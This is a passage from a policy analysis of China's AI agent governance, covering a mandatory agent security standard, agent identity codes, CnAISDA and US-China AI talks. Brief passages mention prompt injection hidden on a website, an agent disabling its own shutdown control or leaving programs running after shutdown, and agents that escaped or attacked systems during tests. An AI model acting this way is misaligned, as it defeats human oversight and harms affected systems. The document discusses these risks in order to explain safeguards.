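CAICT, the MIIT institute that already runs tests and industry pledges, took up the invitation to self-regulate. On 4 November 2026 it led 20 organisations in launching a convention on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi took part. The eight measures include protecting users and improving security, but also connecting agents from different companies and increasing the use of agents in factories and shops. Like the earlier safety commitments, the convention relies on companies to comply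 voluntarily.

### From the CAC's proposal to a drafting order

The mandatory standard, Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications, would bind companies in a way the Opinions do not. It reached TC260 before the Opinions came out. TC260 set up Working Group 9, on AI security, at its meeting in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026. SESEC reports that the group's first session discussed eight new projects and five standards already under way. Two of the new projects were for mandatory standards, one on human-like services and one on agents.

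The CAC proposed the agent standard, and China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, leads the drafting. China Mobile also sells phones and cloud services, so it will probably have to meet the requirements it is writing, as the carmakers did with the automated-driving standard.

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs Working Group 9. His laboratory produced the broadest Chinese evaluation of severe AI risks, and the working group could turn such tests into standards. Sheehan expects the group to become an important place for the party-state's work on frontier AI risks, but it is new, and its members include many companies that would have to take the tests.

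The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) then approved the project. The plan it sent to ministries and committees, 国家标准委 (2026), covers 29 mandatory standards but names only the agent standard in its title. The SAC told the drafters to consult widely, coordinate with the relevant agencies and keep strictly to schedule. On 30 July, MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) described the approval as recent.

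A binding agent standard looks unlikely before 2027. In September, Outlook India still reported only that drafting had begun, and the automated-driving standard took about five months from its first published draft to its release.

### Human approval and an emergency stop

SESEC lists what the draft covers. The examples in the right-hand column apply the requirements to the business trip and do not come from the standard:

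| Requirement | What it could mean on the trip |
|---|---|
| Identification | The hotel can tell which agent is making the booking |
| Control of system permissions | The agent can open the calendar but not the photo album |
| Control of tools | It can use the booking and payment software and nothing else |
| Limits on data | It reads the travel dates and leaves the rest of the inbox alone |
| Human intervention in high-risk operations | The user confirms a large payment that nobody will refund |
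| Protection of inputs and outputs | The agent ignores a command hidden on a hotel's website |
| Logs and monitoring | The record shows who approved the payment |
| Blocking and emergency shutdown | The system stops an agent that begins to book 50 rooms |

These duties would apply to manufacturers, developers and operators, from design to maintenance. The standard covers agents that can use system or local tools to carry out a user's wishes, whether they run in the cloud or on phones, computers or wearable devices.

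TC260's data security group has proposed a companion standard on how agents handle data. It would have agents check their authorisation while they run, for instance before using a tool or writing to long-term memory. Agents would pass on only the information a task needs. A summary of a medical record would keep the same protection as the original, so an agent could not avoid the rules by paraphrasing. In critical infrastructure and government work, some operations would need double verification by humans.

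Human approval and emergency shutdown matter for severe risks as well as for minor harms such as a spoiled trip, so this standard already goes further than the chatbot test. A laboratory could also test a shutdown fairly easily by starting a task, pressing the button and checking what continues to run. But the control has to be out of the agent's reach, because a model that can edit the agent's software could disable a button built into it. The agent may also have started programs on other computers that keep running after it is shut down.

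SESEC's summary includes no requirement to test what the underlying model can do. An agent could have excellent logs and a working stop button and still be very good at breaking into other people's networks. The standard is also for applications that serve users, so it may well not cover agents that a developer runs only in its own laboratory. This gap matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test.

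### Is it too early to bind companies?

Some participants said at the Zhuhai meeting that nobody has defined "intelligent agent" clearly enough, that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation.

The complaint about the definition is justified. The Opinions define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Under the draft standard, an application counts as an agent mainly if it can use tools to carry out a user's wishes. A simple program that sets alarms and opens apps might meet the draft standard's definition but would hardly meet the one in the Opinions. This ambiguity would matter less if the standard were voluntary, but because it is mandatory, a company that misjudges whether its product is covered risks a penalty.

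The complaint that the technology is immature is less persuasive for most of the list. Engineers limited permissions and kept logs long before language models existed, and these duties will probably make sense for the next generation of agents too. Deciding which operations are high-risk is harder, because companies keep giving agents new tasks. The drafters could put the stable duties in the mandatory text and leave the list of high-risk operations to a document that TC260 can revise quickly.

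TC260 is already producing such documents. Its guidelines of 1 July cover an agent from assessment to decommissioning, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. They call for a security assessment before an agent goes into use, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). On 29 July the committee published a draft guide to how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. The comment period closed two weeks later, on 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation*. Companies can try out these requirements before anything similar becomes compulsory.

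### Identity codes for agents

The SAC chose a slower route for GB/Z 185, a separate series on connecting agents, which it presented at a press conference on 26 June 2026 as guidance with no legal obligation. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* lists seven parts, which cover the general architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and use tools. Together they form the Agent Interconnection Protocol, which the Opinions also promote.

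An agent first registers and receives a unique code and credentials. Before exchanging anything, two agents check each other's credentials, and the result determines what each may do. Whoever manages the identities can suspend, restore or revoke them, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. An AI travel agent and a hotel's booking agent from different companies could then work together without special software for each pair. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the framework is meant to lower costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

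CESI, the other large MIIT institute, led the drafting. iXBT gives MIIT's figure of more than 70 participating organisations. 马's Science and Technology Daily article, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, mentions just over 30, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, and counts eight documents instead of seven. In December 2025, Huawei, Tsinghua and China Telecom were among the first organisations chosen to pilot the protocol.

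The SAC plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory once it has enough experience from pilots. SESEC warns that all agents operating in China may then need a Chinese identifier, which would directly affect foreign companies.

| | Agent security standard | GB/Z 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Limit what an agent can do and stop it if necessary | Let agents recognise each other and work together |
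| Led by | China Mobile, after a proposal from the CAC | CESI |
| Force | Mandatory from the start | Guidance; identity codes to become mandatory later |
| Latest known stage | Drafting | Published; more pilots planned |

An identity code helps with accountability because investigators can use it to find the developer of an agent that places fraudulent orders, and other systems can use it to refuse to deal with that agent. This works only if those systems reject agents without a valid code, and criminals who use agents to attack servers will not register them. The code identifies who an agent belongs to but can't be used to tell whether its model is dangerous.

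The two projects also overlap. The last two parts of GB/Z 185 cover how agents interact and use tools, while TC260's draft guide covers the security of those activities. The two texts can divide the work this way, but a developer will have to read both to find out whether they agree.

### What the NDRC coordinates

The NDRC's signature on the Opinions is consistent with Sheehan's report that it has an unpublished coordinating role, though he does not know how well the coordination works. The NDRC publicly leads the AI Plus plan, which is the stated basis of the Opinions.

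Other joint documents allow a partial check. They include the June 2024 standards guide, the 2025 *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* for government offices, from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*.

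| Document | Order of signatures |
|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, July 2023 | CAC, NDRC, five others |
| AI standards guide, June 2024 | MIIT, CAC, NDRC, SAC |
| AI models in government, October 2025 | CAC, NDRC |
| AI in manufacturing | MIIT, CAC, NDRC, others |
| Opinions on agents, May 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT |

The NDRC signs second when the CAC leads and third when MIIT does. This is weaker evidence of its influence than it looks, because after the lead body, Chinese agencies usually sign in a customary order that puts the NDRC ahead of the ministries for education, science and industry. The range of policies it signed matters more. They cover chatbots, standards, government offices, factories and agents, which is what one would expect of a coordinator.

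The NDRC's role in AI Plus could explain the later signatures just as well. The first two are more interesting because they predate that plan, although the NDRC already had a stake in AI through its computing projects.

The NDRC also has a firmer kind of power over agent companies, because it houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Just over two weeks before the Opinions came out, that office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) takes this as a sign that Beijing regards agents as strategically sensitive. However, blocking a foreign takeover does not make an agent safer, and nothing public shows whether the NDRC could make the CAC soften or delay the mandatory standard.

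### The November statement and the AI law

According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report, senior NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said publicly on 3 November 2026 that the NDRC was speeding up work on laws to supervise AI from development to use, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised transition periods, regular reviews of the rules, and regulatory sandboxes in which companies in a given industry could experiment and correct their mistakes.

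Part of this was already government policy. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on laws covering the "healthy development" of AI, shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and important uses. Wang addressed much the same topics. The duty to disclose incidents could be the most useful addition, since companies now have little reason to tell anyone that an agent escaped a test.

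Báo Mới presents the planned standards as among the fullest guidance anywhere for preventing loss of control, but the remarks it reports from Wang contain no test, threshold or date to support this. The remarks do show the NDRC speaking publicly about rules for the whole field, which is better evidence of a coordinating role than another signature would be. The NDRC's two jobs can conflict, because it has to get agents into wide use by 2027 while helping to prepare the law that would restrain them.

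China has no general AI law. In May, Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng named comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI as a priority for 2026, Global Times reported. In November the NDRC was still promising to speed it up. The legislation may be several laws and amendments instead of a single statute. For severe risks, the number of laws matters less than whether any of them covers internal use and lets an agency stop a developer.

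## The China AI Safety and Development Association

No Chinese agency has clear power to stop an AI developer over severe risks, but since February 2025 China has had an organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), that presents itself as the country's AI safety institute. Such institutes are government-backed bodies that study advanced AI models and, in several countries, test them for danger. Britain and the United States announced the first two in 2023 as new government organisations, whereas CnAISDA is a network of eight existing universities, laboratories and research institutes.

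A small circle of researchers wrote most of the detailed public accounts of CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. The same three researchers wrote a shorter assessment for AI Frontiers four months later, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Sheehan, who makes the most specific claim about CnAISDA's place in the bureaucracy, commented on drafts of the first paper. When these accounts agree, they may be based on the same conversations.

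### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite considerable opposition. A vice-minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation, and China signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the same summit. According to Singer and colleagues, this encouraged a group of well-connected Chinese academics to seek an institute of their own.

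At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments declared that they wanted an international network of such institutes. China attended but did not sign. Two months later Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, publicly urged China to set up an institute and join the network. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, did the same, according to Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

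The Communist Party gave them some encouragement that month. At the Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, the leadership called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety, in a passage on large threats to public safety such as natural disasters and pandemics. The official explanation referred to risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official from Jiangsu province later wrote in the People's Daily that the goal also required research on frontier safety and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. The plenum did not promise an institute, and the word *anquan* does not specify which dangers the leaders meant.

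Several groups then appeared to compete for the role. Shanghai got a local safety institute in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in September. The Beijing institute shortened its name to Beijing-AISI and hosted Britain's safety institute for a meeting in October. Its director, Zeng Yi, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) also mentions a website from that September that used the same Chinese name and listed no people involved. A foreign official could easily have mistaken one of these for the national institute, which did not yet exist.

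The United States was due to host the network's first meeting that November. Sheehan writes that foreign contacts told China it would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation, and that parts of the bureaucracy competed to own the new body. The condition seems to have been stricter for China than for others. Elmgren and Guest point out that Kenya and Australia were both invited, although neither had an institute in November 2024. The missing institute may therefore have been a convenient reason to leave China out. Chinese officials also had reason to hesitate, because copying a British and American idea and then being refused entry would have been embarrassing.

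CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", unlike the English one.

In a document for the launch, the founders proposed a global system centred on the United Nations, in which AI safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. They also wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference matters because a threshold, unlike a warning, commits someone to a measurement.

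The founders also wanted the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. This is hard to reconcile with an article Fu published the same week defending open models, because nobody can withdraw the copies once people have downloaded them. She argued that outsiders can find flaws in open models more easily, but conceded that these models may be easier to misuse.

### The eight founders

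| Role | Founding institutions |
|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua University; Peking University |
| Laboratories and research institutes | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); Shanghai AI Laboratory; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| MIIT institutes | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT); China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) |

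CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory tested models before they joined. The CAC has no institute among the eight, not even CNCERT, its emergency response centre. Foreigners who approach CnAISDA therefore meet people who know a lot about testing, but not the officials who run China's compulsory procedure for chatbots.

CCID is the most surprising member. Singer and colleagues found that it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, since it already coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Alternatively, they suggest, it may represent industrial development and balance the members who worry about safety.

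Both explanations are guesses. CnAISDA's contact details are at Tsinghua, and CCID did not co-host its 2026 event in Shanghai, which is weak evidence against the first. The second fits CnAISDA's name and the government's habit of pairing safety with development. But CCID's April 2025 study listed loss of control among the main risks of AI, which suggests that its staff care about more than growth.

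Neither the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) nor the similar body in Shanghai is on the list. The founders may have left both out to avoid favouring either in the contest for the national role. A simpler possible explanation for Beijing-AISI's absence is that Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation, which is a founder, so the network could have his expertise without including his Beijing institute. CnAISDA lists him among the experts on its website. Beijing-AISI continues to work with foreign researchers under its own name, as it did on the World Internet Conference's report on frontier AI in 2026.

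### Leaders at Tsinghua and a possible sponsor in government

CnAISDA did not announce a director when it appeared. DigiChina reported that CnAISDA's website named ten experts without explaining their roles. The association's address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua University, where the three most prominent people connected with CnAISDA work.

Yao, the scientist among them, helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings about extreme risks. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that people would face elimination by far more powerful AI if they did nothing. Xue Lan advises the State Council and leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He also chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms for the Ministry of Science and Technology. Fu, the diplomat, runs Tsinghua's Center for International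 Security and Strategy and has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her in mid-2025.

People like these can take an idea to senior officials without holding office. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the party's Politburo held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the group around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. That is possible, but the Third Plenum had called for AI supervision seven months before CnAISDA launched, so the leaders may have reached this view without the group's influence.

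CnAISDA's position in the state is less clear. Fu wrote that its founders had government support, and AI Frontiers reports that an NDRC official publicly confirmed this. Sheehan says that CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, but that he and others "were told" it is under the NDRC. No known published decision confirms that it is.

Two actions by the NDRC in 2026 make the report more plausible. In July, the NDRC and other agencies published an action plan for international cooperation on AI, and one of its eight parts covers safety governance, according to a state television report in an industrial cybersecurity newsletter. In November, the news site iFeng reported that Wang Ruomeng, the NDRC official who promised faster work on an AI law, had called on countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities and respond to risks. But the NDRC would probably do both even if it were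 only coordinating AI policy in general.

It is also unclear what being "under" the NDRC would involve. The NDRC might pay for events, approve what CnAISDA says abroad, or merely receive reports. Foreign institutes would want to know which, because if the NDRC approves CnAISDA's positions, a remark by Yao at a closed meeting would reflect more than his own opinion as a professor.

### How it compares with institutes abroad

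| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Canadian and French networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Network outside the formal government; reportedly under the NDRC | Government organisation | Government organisation in the Department of Commerce | Existing bodies that share a government mandate |
| Staff | No dedicated staff as of October 2025 | Over 100 full-time | Government staff; number not established | Not established |
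| Own testing | None on record; some members test models | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| Access to models | No known agreement with developers | Through cooperation with companies | Through cooperation with companies | Not established |
| Power to speak for the state | Claims to represent China; limits unclear | Official member of the international network | Official member | Official members |

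CnAISDA had no budget of its own in October 2025, whereas Britain gave its AI safety institute £50 million a year. The British institute's managers can assign their own engineers to repeat a test with a suspicious result. CnAISDA would have to borrow engineers from a member, which might need them for other work.

The British and American institutes have also jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Geopolitechs notes. CnAISDA may need less special access than they do, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights and anyone can test those models. Once the weights are public, however, it is too late to recommend that the developer keep the model private. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, and CnAISDA is not known to have an agreement with any developer.

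CnAISDA's network structure does not by itself explain its weakness. Canada, France and later India also divided the work among existing organisations. Canada and France openly gave their networks a government mandate and joined the international network of institutes as founding members. China could do the same for CnAISDA without creating a new agency.

CnAISDA is also not unusual in lacking the power to stop a model. Elmgren and Guest describe the European Union's AI Office as unique among the institutes because it has regulatory functions. In one respect, CnAISDA's stated aims are closer to those of the first institutes than the newer institutes' aims are. CnAISDA's leaders have repeatedly raised the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI, which neither France nor India discussed when announcing its institute in January 2025.

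### One door for foreigners

The domestic argument for a network is that the government did not have to choose one institution to lead. If it had chosen the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT, the others would have had less reason to help. Each founder now keeps its own work, and the government can still give one of them an official testing role later. Geopolitechs, whose author attended the Paris summit, sees the network less favorably, as a sign that the research institutions lacked a common leader and the government had not decided what it wanted. Both interpretations can be true, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid choosing one institution.

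The association appeals to foreigners because it gives them one place to direct questions. In 2024 Elmgren and Guest argued that without an official counterpart, foreign institutes had to judge for themselves which Chinese organisations mattered. They also expected a central body to be better at consulting interested groups within China and at raising questions with the Communist Party leadership.

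CnAISDA can help with the first problem but seems poorly equipped for the other two. If Britain's institute discovered that a Chinese open model gives a beginner working instructions for a dangerous toxin, it could write to CnAISDA at Tsinghua, and Yao or Xue would probably know whom to call. But CnAISDA has no known duty to pass on the warning and no known power to make the developer answer. It is also unclear who would handle the letter if both men were travelling.

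Geopolitechs made the bluntest sceptical case in early 2025, when CnAISDA was weeks old. It called the association a loose network with no secretariat or executive body and questioned whether CnAISDA could achieve much without authority, resources and a clear agenda. By October, AI Frontiers still found no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language website.

Because CnAISDA is a network, its members' legal problems also affect it. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to the organisations on it. The listing does not forbid all contact, but AI Frontiers notes that the limits are unclear for a technical subject such as AI. CCID does some work for the military industry, which could raise similar concerns. An American laboratory that wanted to share a test method with CnAISDA would have to consider whether it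 was also sharing the method with BAAI. It could avoid this question by dealing only with Tsinghua, which it could do without CnAISDA.

### What CnAISDA has done since

Singer and colleagues suggested the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They wanted to see how seriously China's top leaders treated frontier safety there and whether concrete commitments followed.

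CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels at the conference with Chinese and foreign experts. The speakers discussed risks from AI agents and technical verification, which means ways to check compliance with an agreement about AI. Many in the audience had probably never encountered these subjects. The expanded safety commitments for Chinese companies also came out under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, which had signed the original version, did not sign the expanded one. Premier Li Qiang used the conference to support a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which has a much broader purpose than safety.

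This was a weak result by Singer and colleagues' test. The text of the commitments improved a little, but one of the most important developers was missing. In October the same researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at that year's conference. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that more than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his team's work on automated evaluation and named three main risks: misuse,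 loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion".

Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model", which grades how well an organisation handles AI safety. A month later, TC260 released a draft standard on AI security capability maturity. The two may be related, because the laboratory's director chairs TC260's working group on AI security, but the similar names alone do not prove it. If they are, the foreign guests heard about a future Chinese standard before the public could comment on it, which would be a practical benefit of attending.

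The announcement mentions no joint test, shared document or agreement with a foreign institute. The participants discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, which suggests that this question was still open 17 months after the launch. The organisers say that CnAISDA will strengthen exchanges with foreign institutes, "representing China", but they do not say what it may agree to on the government's behalf.

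There is no known model evaluation or technical standard from 2025 or 2026 under CnAISDA's own name, and no known joint research with a foreign institute in that period. The association may still have been active, since closed meetings leave few public traces and its members publish under their own names.

The more concrete technical links have bypassed CnAISDA. The Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, an evaluation tool from Britain's institute, for its own tests of frontier risks. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model fail. In both cases the Chinese partner had engineers who could do the work. So far CnAISDA has shown that it can bring influential people together, which supports part of the argument for a single point of contact. There is no public case of a foreign concern raised through CnAISDA changing what a Chinese regulator or developer did.

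### Outside the international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to advance the science of AI safety across borders. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, but some Chinese experts joined individual meetings in San Francisco, according to DigiChina.

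Creating CnAISDA removed one obstacle to membership, but China was still not a member when the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as the year before. The members had met in San Diego shortly before the name change, and Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) quotes the official explanation that the change reflects a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, with an emphasis on developing tests together.

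UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the network has since met in Seoul to continue work on good evaluation practice. We found no record that China joined the network in 2026, applied to join or attended as an observer.

The new emphasis could make Chinese participation easier to defend, because engineers can compare ways of measuring a model without agreeing on a policy. But it also makes CnAISDA a less natural participant. A meeting on test methods needs the people who run the tests, and in China they work for CnAISDA's members, such as CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. CnAISDA could choose the delegation, but nearly all the delegates would have to come from those members.

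Many Chinese participants at the Paris summit saw the network as part of an American effort to keep China out, according to Geopolitechs. They thought its members were agreeing on common tests that could become the rules in practice, without China having a say. Some Chinese experts feared that China would respond by building a rival system. AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) reports that China has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 other countries signed up to in July 2026. The organization deals with AI governance in general and does not replace the network's technical work.

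Cooperation does not require membership. Britain's institute met Beijing-AISI before CnAISDA existed, and Chinese experts took part in the San Francisco meeting although China had no seat. A foreign institute and the Shanghai laboratory could start small by running the same harmless test on the same open model and comparing scores. CnAISDA could help arrange this, but the laboratory would have to do the work and both governments would have to tolerate it.

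## Who speaks for China in government talks on AI

CnAISDA claims to represent China among the world's AI safety institutes, but the Chinese and American governments discuss AI through other people. In 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them for the United States. The two men also negotiate over tariffs, and they have held one confirmed session on AI, in New York in September. The governments have also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but the public statements do not name the Chinese office that would respond to a warning.

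### A different lead each time

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sheehan reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, which also included MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. China was therefore represented by nearly every agency that matters for its AI policy. Sheehan believes the American side came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. No second round followed under President Biden.

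Since 2023, China has sent someone from a different part of the state to each major meeting:

| Meeting | Who led for China | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister at MOST | Science policy |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Foreign ministry, North America department | Relations with the United States |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Industry; he oversees MIIT |
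| New York talks, September 2026 | He Lifeng, vice premier | Economic policy and trade talks |

Some of this variety comes from the hosts. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France sent an early invitation at leader level. In 2026 the United States put Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge, and his counterpart on trade was already He. Still, a foreign official who got to know MOST's experts at Bletchley would have had to start again with diplomats in Geneva and with economic officials in New York.

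### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The 2026 talks began with President Trump's visit to Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*, reports that Bessent announced discussions on AI and a protocol on best practices, meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead. China's vice-minister of finance, Liao Min, reportedly helped arrange the dialogue before the summit. His ministry has little to do with AI policy, but it is the natural counterpart of the US Treasury.

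He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks. The commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism and named the two men as the leads for their countries. The spokesman did not list the other participants, so it is unclear whether the CAC or any other AI regulator attended. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, "What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue").

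Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese foreign ministry reported much the same outcome, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese ministry kept using "AI".

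The foreign ministry had led in Geneva, but it supported the new dialogue without speaking for it. On 28 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through the dialogue, Xinhua reported. Ten days later a journalist asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it, according to Beijing Daily. Spokespeople often use this phrase to avoid a question, so it does not prove that the ministry was uninformed.

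Bessent set out his hopes for the next round on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore an incident mechanism, but that its scope and operation were still unclear. This is weaker than the September announcement that they would establish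 one. The difference may only be the newspaper's choice of words, but nobody had announced any working details between September and the meeting.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a statement that Biden and Xi wanted people to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but officials who want to apply it have only Bessent's summary.

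It is unclear whether the dialogue has met a second time. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for "the 27th", apparently of November, and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. It named no source for the date. The White House called the November meeting the "next exchange", so it evidently counted the New York session as the first.

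### Who would answer a warning

If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an Ohio hospital's computers on a Saturday night, American officials would want to know whether this was an accident or an attack, and whether anyone could stop the agent. They would need someone in China who could reach the company within minutes and whose word the American government would trust.

Several Chinese bodies could do part of this. CNCERT, the emergency centre in the CAC's system, handles cyberattacks and could probably trace the agent. MIIT oversees the telecommunications networks, and the police could order the company to cooperate. The foreign ministry could pass messages at any hour but would have to ask somebody else what had happened. He Lifeng has the rank to give an assurance, but presumably has no technical staff on duty. CnAISDA has useful contacts but no known duty to respond. None of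 them has publicly claimed the job.

The choice of office depends partly on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks an incident that affects the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both presidents.

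A cyber emergency centre is suited to the Ohio case but would be a poor place to report that a model had helped someone make a pathogen, or that a developer had lost control of a model in its own laboratory. A single office handling all these reports would need authority to call in other experts. The two countries also agreed in September to improve crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an American officer sees an intrusion into a power grid and cannot tell whether AI caused it, it is unclear which of the two channels the officer should use.

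Triolo argues that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to disclose serious incidents, because it cannot report an incident it has not heard about. The two countries could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. In early November, an NDRC official promised a disclosure duty of this kind as part of the planned AI legislation, but it is not yet law.

Yuyuan Tantian raises many of the same questions as Triolo about which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It argues that the mechanism cannot remain a verbal promise. Its account is not an official negotiating position, but it cites someone on the negotiating side. The overlap suggests that experts in both countries agree on what is missing, which should make the channel easier to negotiate than most subjects.

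### Which agency for which subject

Sheehan matches subjects to the Chinese organisations that he considers best placed to discuss them:

| Subject | Best counterpart | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
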